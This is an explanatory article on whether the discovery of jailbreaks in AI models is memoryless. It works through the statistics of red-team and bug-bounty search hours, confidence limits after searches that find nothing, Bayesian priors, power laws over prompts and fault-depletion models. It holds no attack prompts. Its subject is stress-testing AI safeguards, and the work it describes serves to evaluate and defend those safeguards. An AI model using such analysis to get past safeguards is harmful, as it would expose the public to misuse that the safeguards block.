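# Is jailbreak discovery memoryless? What red-team search time says about the jailbreaks not yet found

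## Jailbreaks, search effort and waiting times without memory

A jailbreak is an input or method that makes an AI system produce output that its safeguards should block. Most of these systems are large language models, which write text or code in reply to a user's request. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with chemical weapons or with breaking into computers. Many developers also add classifiers, separate AI models that check each exchange and stop it if it appears harmful. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wrote that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

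If some jailbreaks will always remain, it matters how hard they are to find. Developers therefore pay people to look for them, then publish how long those people searched and what they found. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours attacking its model Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Concluding from such a figure that few jailbreaks are left, or that the next one is at least another 1,000 hours away, requires an assumption about how the chance of a find in the next hour depends on the hours already spent. In the simplest case, the chance stays the same regardless of the hours spent, and statisticians call the wait memoryless. This means that however long the search has gone on without a find, the remaining time has the same distribution as it had at the start.

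### Red teams, bounties and universal jailbreaks

A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks a system with the developer's consent to find its weaknesses. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the practice as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. Some red teamers are employees or contractors, and others join through a bug bounty, which offers money to outsiders who report a qualifying flaw. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* a bounty they ran for Anthropic through the platform HackerOne. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. Anthropic's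 *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Novelty matters when counting finds, because a hundred successful uses of one method are still one jailbreak.

A universal jailbreak is a method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, whereas a narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be. Sharma and colleagues require the method to reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draw out detailed, specific answers, so that the attacker in effect has the model without its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a procedure that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out and that gets the same response to a question as unrestricted access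 would.

A real campaign needs a threshold for what counts as a discovery. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave red teamers eight target questions and graded the answers against those of an unguarded model. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five of the eight, each with at least half the unguarded model's score. To count as universal, it had to answer all eight.

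Developers report hours because safeguards burden attackers largely by taking up their time. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could use this time to argue that the risk of misuse stays below a set level. For each red teamer, the developer plots harmful requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards, then compares the time required with an estimate of how long a malicious novice would keep trying. If finding a jailbreak takes longer than the model's help would save, the safeguards can deter misuse even though jailbreaks exist. Anthropic described its goal for Fable 5 similarly, as making any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone uses them at scale. Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks also considers effort. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability,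 and one already in public circulation gets full marks.

The UK AI Security Institute compares models by the expert effort needed to jailbreak them, and found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's summary, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. But such comparisons need similar test conditions. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that, after a short test of Fable 5, the institute cautioned that the time and effort involved did not measure the safeguards' relative robustness, because the testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

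### The geometric and exponential distributions

Suppose someone rolls a fair die until a six comes up. Each roll succeeds with probability p = 1/6, whatever the earlier rolls were. Let T be the number of the roll that brings the first six. For T to exceed n, the first n rolls must all fail, so

P(T > n) = (1 − p)^n.

This is the geometric distribution. Its mean is 1/p, which for the die is six rolls. Ten rolls without a six happen about 16% of the time, and a gambler who has just sat through them may feel that a six is due. It isn't. The average wait from that point is another six rolls, as it was at the start. To prove this for any p, take the probability of n further failures given m failures so far:

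P(T > m + n | T > m) = (1 − p)^(m+n) / (1 − p)^m = (1 − p)^n = P(T > n).

The number m has dropped out, and that is all memorylessness means.

Hours run continuously, and for them the counterpart is the exponential distribution, P(T > t) = exp(−rt), where r is the rate of finds per hour and 1/r is the mean wait. The same division gives

P(T > s + t | T > s) = exp(−r(s + t)) / exp(−rs) = exp(−rt) = P(T > t).

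The geometric distribution in discrete time and the exponential in continuous time are the only memoryless distributions. If G(t) = P(T > t), memorylessness requires G(s + t) = G(s)G(t). In discrete time, this gives G(2) = G(1)^2, G(3) = G(1)^3 and so on, which is the geometric formula with G(1) = 1 − p. In continuous time, the only functions that satisfy the equation and fall steadily towards zero are exponentials. Calling a search memoryless is therefore a strong claim, because it fixes the shape of the distribution and leaves only one number, p or r, to estimate.

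### Discovery rate, censoring and units of effort

The discovery rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance of a find in the next unit of effort, given none since the last find. In continuous time it is a chance per unit of time, equal to the probability density of T at time t divided by P(T > t). *Breaking Hypothesis Testing for Failure Rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) applies this definition to machine failures in Microsoft's cloud. A wait is memoryless exactly when its discovery rate is constant, as it is for the die (1/6 at every roll) and for an exponential wait (r at every moment).

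Many ordinary searches don't have a constant discovery rate. When someone looks for the ace of spades by turning over a shuffled pack one card at a time, the discovery rate is 1/52 at the first card, 1/51 at the second if the first wasn't the ace, and 1 if only the last card is left. The rate rises because each failure rules out a place where the ace might have been. In other searches the rate falls, for instance when the easy finds come first.

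A published rate is usually an average, calculated by dividing the number of finds by the total effort. Pandey and colleagues compare this to a car's average speed, which can be calculated from distance and time whether or not the speed was steady. An average rate is therefore no evidence that the underlying rate was constant.

Many searches end without a find. If someone rolls the die 20 times without a six, which happens about 2.6% of the time, and then stops, they know only that T is greater than 20. Statisticians call such a search censored, meaning that it ended without a find and so gives only a lower limit on the waiting time. An ordinary die is known to have a six, but 20 failures with an unfamiliar die could mean either that a six is rare or that the die has none.

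Whether a search counts as censored depends on what the searchers were looking for. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The search therefore includes a find if the target is a high-risk vulnerability, but is censored if the target is a universal jailbreak.

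Those hours were also a total over many people. The one jailbreak found took 30 hours, and most of the rest of the 1,736 hours came from participants who stopped without finding one. Adding the hours together treats one person's hundredth hour as equal to another person's first. That is harmless if everyone finds jailbreaks at the same constant rate. If people get better with practice or run out of ideas, a thousand hours from one person and ten hours each from a hundred people are different searches, and the total doesn't distinguish them.

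The rate of discovery also depends on whether search effort is measured in attempts, queries, person-hours or computing power. In the search just described, one find works out at 0.005 per thousand attempts, which at an average of some 114 attempts an hour is about 0.6 per thousand hours. If a program sent attempts a hundred times faster, and they were as good as a person's, the rate per attempt would stay the same but the rate per hour would rise a hundredfold. A rate can therefore be constant in one unit and not in another, so anyone claiming that discovery is memoryless needs to specify the unit.

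Another drawback of hours is that they have to be estimated. Sharma and colleagues divided their usage logs into slots of fixed length, counted the slots in which each participant was active, and calibrated the result against self-reported hours. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warned that relying on self-reports may have inflated the figure. The upper end of that interval is more than twice the lower, so any rate per hour is uncertain by the same factor, in addition to the uncertainty due to chance.

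### Three questions about memory

People who ask whether jailbreaking is memoryless may have any of three things in mind.

They may be asking whether repeated attempts at one fixed request are independent of each other. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same input can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. If each attempt starts a fresh conversation, and the input, model and safeguards stay the same, the attempts are roughly independent and equally likely to succeed, so the number needed for a first success should roughly follow a geometric distribution. This approximation is less accurate if the attempts share a conversation or the developer changes the safeguards between them.

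They may instead mean the search for new methods, and whether the wait for the next distinct jailbreak is independent of the effort already spent. In this search, the attacker keeps changing what to try, methods already on the list no longer count, and the attacker may learn from failure. For most of their programme, Sharma and colleagues helped participants learn by telling each one which answers had passed and then allowing one more try. The developer may also repair the system during the search. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues retrains its models every 24 hours on newly identified jailbreaks.

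Or they may want to know how many jailbreak methods remain to be found. A waiting time is at best indirect evidence of that number.

Even if repeated jailbreak attempts are independent, the rate of finding new jailbreaks can change during a search, and the wait for the next one can depend on how long the search has already run. Suppose someone rolls a fair six-sided die and counts only faces that have not come up before. The rolls are independent, yet the first is certain to show a new face, while the sixth face takes another six rolls on average once the other five have appeared. The discovery rate is constant between finds but drops with each one, so someone who has already rolled a dozen times will usually wait longer for a new face than someone who has just begun.

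The rate at which jailbreaks are found does not determine how many remain. For example, one die might have six sides with one red face, and another thirty sides with five red faces. If rolling red counts as a success, both have a discovery rate of 1/6. Their waiting times have the same distribution, so nobody could tell the dice apart from a record of waiting times, however long. If one red face on each die is then painted over, as a developer might repair one reported jailbreak, the chance of red falls to zero on the six-sided die but only from 5/30 to 4/30 on the thirty-sided die.

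## Theory: what a constant discovery rate allows one to infer

If the discovery rate is constant at some unknown r finds per hour, and does not change after a find, then the finds form a Poisson process. The number of finds in T hours varies randomly around rT, and the waits between finds are exponentially distributed. A record of hours and finds then supports firm conclusions about how high r could be, weaker conclusions about how long a further search will go without a find, and no conclusions about how many jailbreaks remain.

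### Estimating the rate

The obvious estimate of r is the number of finds divided by the hours. Pandey and colleagues prove that this is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of r that makes the observed record most probable. For n finds in T hours, the probability of the record is proportional to r^n exp(−rT). Its logarithm, n ln r − rT, has slope n/r − T, which is zero when r = n/T. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many records is the true rate. Its variance is r/T, which shrinks as T grows.

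The estimate also counts the hours spent on searches that found nothing. If one person finds a jailbreak after 30 hours and nine others each give up after 30 hours, the estimated rate is one find per 300 hours. Leaving out the nine would make the system look ten times as easy to jailbreak.

An estimate of the discovery rate is very rough when it rests on only a few finds. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours against Constitutional Classifiers++. The standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.000015 to 0.0032 per hour, a more than 200-fold range.

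### The limit after a search with no finds

After no finds, n/T is zero. That is a poor answer, because a system with a low but positive rate could easily produce the same record. It is more useful to ask how high the rate could be before a clean search becomes implausible. The chance of no find in T hours is exp(−rT), and setting it to 5% gives

exp(−rT) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

Anthropic reported 1,000 hours of searching without a find in its bounty on Claude Fable 5, which puts the 95% upper limit on the discovery rate at 0.003 finds per hour. At any higher rate, a search of that length would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

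At a rate of 0.003 per hour, 10,000 further hours of searching would still yield 30 jailbreaks on average, and a hundred people working full time could complete those hours in two and a half weeks. The average wait at that rate is only 333 hours, so a 1,000-hour search that finds nothing does not show that the next find is another 1,000 hours away. Even if the true average wait were 1,000 hours, a search of that length would find nothing 37% of the time.

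The same rule works for attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the upper limit on the chance p of success comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives about 3/n unless n is small. Doctors use this rule for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 patients and advise surgeons to remember it when they read a report of zero complications. By this rule, a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate as high as 3%.

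The limit is inversely proportional to search time, so a red team would need 30,000 hours without a find to bring it down to one find per 10,000 hours. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and at 99% the limit would be 4.6/T.

Treating the limit as a best guess is also a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Suppose red teams find no jailbreaks in 1,000 hours on one system and none in 100 hours on another. The limits are 0.003 and 0.03 per hour. A customer who read these as estimates would conclude that the second system was ten times as easy to jailbreak, when the only known difference is how long people searched.

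### Memory in the process and memory in belief

Even if discovery is memoryless, searching for 1,000 hours without finding a jailbreak helps predict the next 1,000, unless you already know the discovery rate r.

In practice nobody knows r, and hours without a find are evidence about it. Suppose a system's rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001 per hour. Before the search, the chance of a find in the first hour is about 0.005, the average of the two. A 500-hour search would find nothing 0.7% of the time at the higher rate and 95% of the time at the lower one. After 500 hours without a find, the odds are therefore about 140 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, and the chance of a find in the next hour is about 0.00017. The estimate falls about thirtyfold because the observer has learned about r, even though the process is memoryless and neither the system nor the search has changed.

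*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this argument about software that must almost never fail. Its main example is civil aircraft, where the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. It discusses how confident anyone could be in a program after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure.

Their answer is Bayesian. An observer starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of r seems beforehand, and then adjusts it to the evidence. To represent ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini used a flat prior, which gives every value of r the same weight. After T clean hours, each value's weight is proportional to exp(−rT), the chance that a search at that rate would have stayed clean. Scaled so that the total is 1, the distribution is T exp(−rT). Averaging the chance of t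 more clean hours over it, with r running from zero to infinity, gives

P(t more clean hours | T clean hours) = ∫ exp(−rt) · T exp(−rT) dr = T/(T + t).

So after 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. However long a search has been clean, it has an even chance of staying clean for as long again. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for safety-critical software, an observer with no prior information who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

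On the same assumptions, the chance of finding a jailbreak in the next hour is about 1/T after T hours without a find, or 0.001 after 1,000 hours and 0.0005 after 2,000. The chance falls only because a longer search without a find makes lower values of the constant rate r more probable, so the fall is not a sign that jailbreaks are running out.

The flat prior also helps to interpret the 30 finds that the 95% limit allows. After 1,000 clean hours, it gives a 5% chance that r exceeds 0.003, which matches the limit. But the mean of r is 0.001, so the expected number of finds in the next 10,000 hours is ten, and the chance of 30 or more is about 6%.

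These predictions depend heavily on the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves called the flat one rather unrealistic. They also derived a formula for a whole family of priors with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

P(t more clean hours | T clean hours) = ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^a.

The flat prior corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. A prior proportional to 1/√r, also commonly used to represent ignorance, corresponds to a = 1/2 and b = 0. It gives a 30% chance of another 10,000 clean hours, compared with 9% under the flat prior. A prior proportional to 1/r gives no usable prediction after a search with no finds, because the resulting weights do not add up to a finite total. Winkler and colleagues also find that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when nothing has happened yet. They recommend a prior that includes whatever information is available.

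None of these priors assigns any probability to r being exactly zero, so all of them imply that a find will come eventually. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models repeated attempts at harmful requests, and in one extension a fixed fraction of the requests can never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. The same approach works for a whole search. In the last row of the table below, the observer initially considers r equally likely to be zero or positive.

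| Belief about r before 1,000 clean hours | Chance of another 1,000 clean hours | Chance of another 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that r is 0.001 per hour | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Flat prior | 50% | 9% |
| Prior proportional to 1/√r | 71% | 30% |
| Exponential prior with mean 0.01 per hour | 52% | 10% |
| Even chance that r is zero; otherwise the same exponential prior | 96% | 92% |

Whether the last row is reasonable depends on the target of the search. A rate of exactly zero is quite plausible if one fixed program keeps attacking one narrow request, but much less plausible for universal jailbreaks of a whole system. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that people would probably find universal jailbreaks of its model eventually. Evidence for a rate of zero would also have to come mostly from outside the search. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*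 (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) suggests one source, good engineering practice, which it argues is evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults of the relevant kind.

A strong prior can make a short test look more informative than it was. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples from 1993, an observer wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. One prior that gives this result after a test with no failures (a = 0.11, b = 837.2) put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

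### Why the rate does not give the number remaining

Suppose one system has ten jailbreaks, each with a discovery rate of 0.01 per hour, and another has 1,000, each with a rate of 0.0001. If searchers find each jailbreak independently of the others, the chance that they have found none by hour t is the product of the chances that they have missed each one. Multiplying these exponentials adds their rates, so both systems have a total rate of 0.1 per hour and an average wait of ten hours for the first find. The estimate n/T, the limit 3/T and the prediction T/(T + t) all concern this total, so none of them can distinguish the two systems.

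As with the six-sided and thirty-sided dice, the systems begin to differ once jailbreaks are removed after being found, either because the developer repairs them or because the searchers count only new ones. After five finds, the total discovery rate has halved to 0.05 per hour in the first system but is still 0.0995 in the second. In 100 hours, searchers would find about six of the ten jailbreaks in the first system and about ten of the 1,000 in the second.

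A discovery rate that stayed constant through many finds and repairs would be evidence against a small supply of equally findable jailbreaks, but it would not show how large the supply was. With N such jailbreaks and a starting rate of 0.1, the rate after i finds is 0.1(1 − i/N). For any given i, this approaches 0.1 as N grows, so a constant rate fits a supply of a million about as well as an unlimited one. A constant rate also would not prove that the supply was large, because searchers who improved with practice could keep the rate steady while a small supply ran down.

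Search times can therefore be used to estimate the number of jailbreaks only if the waits between finds lengthen as fewer jailbreaks remain to be found. Depletion models rely on this lengthening. One of the oldest is the Jelinski–Moranda model of software faults, which assumes a fixed number of equally findable faults. *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability* (1981) attributes many of the model's nonsensical results to data in which reliability was getting worse. It also gives a condition for the estimated number of faults to be finite, which in effect requires later waits to be longer on balance than earlier ones. If the waits are all equal, the best-fitting number of faults is infinite.

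The estimated number of jailbreaks can be infinite by chance even when the true number is finite. Spreij derives how often this happens in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*. With 1,000 equally findable jailbreaks and ten finds, each repaired, the estimate would be infinite nearly half the time, because the true discovery rate falls by only about 1% between the first find and the tenth, far less than the random variation in the times between finds.

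For some decisions the count doesn't matter. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure settings menu affect fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen. They argue that someone deciding whether to release a program needs to know how likely users are to meet a defect, which a count does not provide. Similarly, a developer who wants to know how soon an attacker will get through the present safeguards needs the total rate, whether it comes from ten jailbreaks or 1,000.

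The count matters much more to a developer who repairs each jailbreak as testers find it. The first five repairs would halve the discovery rate in the ten-jailbreak system but lower it by only 0.5% in the 1,000-jailbreak system. The count also affects how often testers find a jailbreak before an attacker does. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives the example of a tester who spends 10 million hours a year and finds 100,000 bugs, while an attacker finds just one. The chance that the tester has also found the attacker's bug is only 10%, which implies about a million bugs in total. In the two systems above, 100 hours of testing would have a 63% chance of finding any given jailbreak if there were ten, but only a 1% chance if there were 1,000.

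### Treating hours as interchangeable

All of these calculations represent effort by a single number, T, so they treat every hour as equivalent. Pandey and colleagues make the same assumption about Microsoft's cloud when they measure interruptions per 100 machine-years, which counts 100 machines running for one year the same as one machine running for 100 years. This is a stronger assumption for people who search for jailbreaks than for rented machines, where it may be reasonable.

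Suppose 100 people each search for ten hours and find nothing, but only one of them has the skill to find a jailbreak. The other 990 hours provide no evidence about what a skilled person could do. The limit on the skilled person's rate comes from their own ten hours, so it is 3/10, or 0.3 per hour, a hundred times the pooled limit of 0.003. The record would not rule out an equally skilled attacker finding 30 jailbreaks in 100 hours. The pooled limit applies to the average rate over the hours this group worked, and it holds for another group only if that group's average is no higher.

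The tests of Fable 5 hint that some groups' hours were more productive than others'. At the model's launch, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window, while the much longer bounty had produced none. This is weak evidence that the institute's hours were more productive, because it had made progress but not yet found a universal jailbreak. In its later statement about the US directive, Anthropic combined the work of the US government, the institute, private organisations and its own teams into "thousands of hours in total". Dividing 3 by that total would give a tighter upper limit on the discovery rate than the bounty alone, but only by assuming that every group's hours were equally productive.

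Applying the result to attackers also assumes that they search in much the same way as the testers did. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warned in 1993 that failure data from software testing can predict failures in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of what users will do. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) observes that papers on software reliability rarely discuss whether tests match customers' use.

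The match is harder to achieve with jailbreaks, because attackers choose their inputs to get past the safeguards. They may work for longer than any tester, share methods with each other, or make requests that no tester tried. Testing can also overstate the risk, since many would-be attackers are less skilled than an invited specialist, and a developer that monitors its users may ban them partway through a search.

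Automation makes it easier to increase T but does not remove the problem. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their argument and noted that faster computers had made very long software tests feasible, and that other doubts had then become more important, such as whether the testing equipment and the method of judging the results could be trusted. If a program attacked a model for a million hours without finding a jailbreak, the limit would be 0.000003 per hour. That limit would apply only to the program's own discovery rate, since a person who tried a kind of attack the program does not use might succeed in an afternoon.

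Some testers measure effort in money instead. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Money puts human labour and computing on one scale, and if the chance of a find per dollar is constant, the upper limit on that chance after a search that finds nothing is again 3/T, where T is the number of dollars spent. This still assumes that a dollar buys an attacker as much progress as it buys a tester, but it buys more for an attacker who starts from a method someone else has worked out.

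## Theory: why the rate falls when easy jailbreaks are found first

The discovery rate can fall during a search for two reasons. The first is heterogeneity. Some prompts, systems or searchers yield jailbreaks faster than others, so the cases still without a find after a long time are mostly the slow ones. This lowers the average rate even if nobody removes or repairs anything. The second is depletion, in which each find leaves fewer jailbreaks to look for, so the rate falls even if all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. A developer who sees the rate falling needs to know which is the cause, because only depletion means that fewer jailbreaks remain.

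### Mixing easy and hard prompts

A hypothetical red team has 100 forbidden requests and sends each one repeatedly, in a fresh conversation every time, until the model answers it. Fifty of the requests are easy and succeed with probability 0.2 per attempt. The other fifty are hard and succeed with probability 0.01. Each request's probability stays the same however many attempts have failed, so the number of attempts it takes follows a geometric distribution.

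On the first attempt, the team expects 10 successes among the easy requests and 0.5 among the hard ones, a success rate of 10.5%. After ten attempts, about 5 easy and 45 hard requests remain, and the success rate on the eleventh is 3.0%. After thirty attempts, nearly all the remaining requests are hard, and the rate is 1.03%. The rate has fallen tenfold even though the wait for each request is memoryless. A constant rate of 10.5% would leave about 4 requests after thirty attempts, rather than the 37 that actually remain.

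In general, the success rate on attempt n + 1 is the average of p over the requests that have failed n times:

E[p(1 − p)^n] / E[(1 − p)^n],

where E stands for the average over all the requests at the start. Each failure shifts the weight towards requests with a low p, so this ratio can only fall, unless every p is the same. With exponential waits, the pooled rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of r among the cases still waiting. It therefore levels off once those cases are all alike, as it does here near 1%.

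The arithmetic is the same as for an observer who is unsure of a constant rate and lowers the estimate after each hour without a find. Here, though, the rate varies between the requests themselves, not just in an observer's beliefs about one system.

Pooling searchers of different skill also makes the rate fall. If the skilled participants in a bounty find something early and stop, most of the later search hours come from people who are less likely to find anything. A skilled newcomer would still find a jailbreak as quickly as the first skilled participants did.

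### From exponential waits to a power law

Real prompts don't fall neatly into two groups. A common way to describe a continuous spread of rates is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to r^(a − 1) exp(−br) and whose mean is a/b. When a is small, many of the rates lie close to zero. Averaging the exponential survival curve over this distribution gives

P(T > t) = ∫ exp(−rt) · [b^a r^(a − 1) exp(−br) / Γ(a)] dr = (b/(b + t))^a,

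where Γ(a) is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. The integral is easy because multiplying by exp(−rt) only replaces b with b + t. The discovery rate is a/(b + t), which falls steadily towards zero. Once t is much larger than b, the curve is close to (b/t)^a, a power law: each doubling of the search time multiplies the share of prompts still unbroken by the same factor, 2^(−a).

With a = 1/2 and b = 10 hours, the mean rate is 0.05 per hour. If every prompt had exactly that rate, 1.1% would survive 90 hours of search. With gamma-distributed rates, 32% survive. For those prompts, the discovery rate has dropped from 0.05 to 0.005 per hour, and the median further wait has grown from 30 hours to 300.

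When search is measured in attempts instead of hours, the Beta distribution replaces the gamma. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses it to derive a failure share that falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts.

Researchers had already seen power laws of this kind in data. When a language model makes k independent attempts at each task in a set, the negative logarithm of the average success rate often follows a·k^(−b). (When success is close to 100%, this nearly equals the share of tasks still failing.) *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling, because if each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The paper examines results on 128 mathematics problems and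 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem or prompt, yet for most models the average over all of them followed a power law.

Prompts with very small p explain this. After k attempts, nearly all prompts with p far above 1/k have succeeded, but few with p far below 1/k have. The failure share is therefore roughly the share of prompts with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks in proportion to (1/k)^b, so does the failure share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a density proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero produces a power law with exponent b, and that under mild conditions only such a density does. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and about one prompt in 1,000 still fails after 1,000 attempts. If the density is 1/(2√p), which puts more prompts near zero, then b = 1/2 and nearly 3% still fail.

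The same reasoning explains an exception in the data. For one model, Llama 3 8B, failures fell faster than any power law. Attackers broke every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no large group of near-impossible prompts to slow the average decline.

The prompts that determine the exponent are also the hardest to measure. A prompt with a success chance of one in a million will probably show no successes in 10,000 attempts, just like a prompt with no chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a distribution to all the prompts. For those with no successes, the fit uses only how many there are, not their individual rates. They also conjecture that the power law may arise partly because people who build test sets deliberately choose tasks with a spread of difficulty. If that is right, the exponent depends partly on the choice of prompts, and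 the same model could have a different exponent on a different set.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, cover power-law and exponential behaviour with one formula. For large k, they show that the failure share is approximately

C · k^(−ν) · exp(−μk).

The number μ depends on the most resistant prompts, because exp(−μ) is the highest probability, over all prompts, that a single attempt fails. The number ν measures how rare prompts close to that extreme are, and a larger ν means they are rarer. If some prompts come arbitrarily close to being perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law is left. If 1% of attempts succeed on even the most resistant prompt, μ is about 0.01. The exponential factor then makes little difference over the first few dozen attempts, but by the thousandth it has cut the failure share by a factor of more than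 20,000.

A switch from a power law to an exponential may come from the finite size of the test set. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, points out that any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once the others have been jailbroken, the curve follows that prompt's exponential. A larger set would postpone the switch. Biroli also disputes that the power law's exponent is fixed. If the success chances have a log-normal distribution, which thins out towards zero faster than any power of p, the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, and a power law fitted to a short test will overestimate how many prompts remain unbroken after a long one. The disagreement is about the shape of the distribution near zero, where a test of ordinary length has almost no data. With either shape, the pooled rate falls because the easier prompts tend to be jailbroken first, leaving the harder ones.

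### Removing jailbreaks as searchers find them

Unlike unequal prompts, which each have their own wait, unequal jailbreaks within a single system have rates that add up to one total. The wait for the first find is therefore exponential, however unequal the rates are. The total changes only when somebody finds a jailbreak and its rate drops out of the sum.

The Jelinski–Moranda model, published in 1972 for software faults, describes the simplest case of a falling discovery rate. A system starts with N jailbreaks, each with the same discovery rate f, and each find removes one. Before the i-th find, N − i + 1 jailbreaks remain, so the total rate is (N − i + 1)f and the mean wait is 1/((N − i + 1)f). With N = 10 and f = 0.01 per hour, the mean wait is 10 hours for the first find, 20 hours for the sixth, when five jailbreaks remain, and 100 hours for the tenth. Finding all ten takes 293 hours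 on average, just over a third of which is spent on the last one.

The rate is constant during each of these waits and changes only when a jailbreak is found. But with mixed prompts, the rate falls even while the search is finding nothing.

The model makes strong assumptions about repair. *Function Based Nonlinear Least Squares and Application to Jelinski–Moranda Software Reliability Model* (2011) lists them: programmers remove each fault the instant they detect it, removal introduces no new faults, and every fault is as likely to turn up in testing as in real use. If a red team leaves the system unchanged and does not count duplicates, removal is perfect by definition, provided the team can tell a new jailbreak from a variant of an old one. If the developer repairs the system, the assumptions hold only if each repair blocks exactly one jailbreak and leaves the discovery rates of the others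 unchanged. A new classifier might well block several related jailbreaks at once, and the rate would then drop by more than f. The rate can also rise after a repair. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that in ordinary software, one fault can make others unreachable until someone fixes it.

### Estimating the number from lengthening waits

To estimate N from a record of m waits x₁, …, x_m, an analyst looks for the values of N and f that make the record most probable. For any given N, the best f is the number of finds divided by the total exposure, which is each wait multiplied by the number of jailbreaks still available during it:

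f = m / Σ (N − i + 1) x_i.

Substituting this into the likelihood leaves a function of N alone, and the estimate is the value of N that maximizes it. If the waits do not lengthen enough, the function keeps rising as N grows, so the estimate is infinite.

*Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size* (Berchenko, 2026) gives a short proof of the exact condition for the estimate to be finite. Each wait gets a label equal to the number of finds that came before it, from 0 to m − 1. The estimate is finite if the average of these labels, weighted by the length of each wait, is greater than their plain average, (m − 1)/2. Otherwise it is infinite.

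The estimate is fragile. Suppose, for example, that the first four waits in the ten-jailbreak system match their expected lengths of 10, 11.1, 12.5 and 14.3 hours, and only the fifth varies.

| Fifth wait (hours) | Estimated number of jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| 16.7 (its expected length) | 10 |
| 12 | 19 |
| 10 | nearly 40 |
| 8 | infinite |

The fifth wait would last eight hours or less 38% of the time, even though the system contains ten jailbreaks and the searchers have already found half of them.

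The estimate of N improves slowly as testers find more faults. Berchenko calculates that, in a system with 10,000 faults of which testers have found and removed 1,000, the estimate is still infinite about 18% of the time. The number of finds needed to tell a finite supply from an inexhaustible one grows in proportion to N^(2/3). For 1,000 jailbreaks, that is on the order of 100 finds, and by Berchenko's calculation a record of exactly 100 would still give an infinite estimate about 39% of the time. The 1,736-hour search of Constitutional Classifiers++ produced one high-risk vulnerability. Under this model, that result carries no information about N, because one completed wait can't show whether waits are getting longer.

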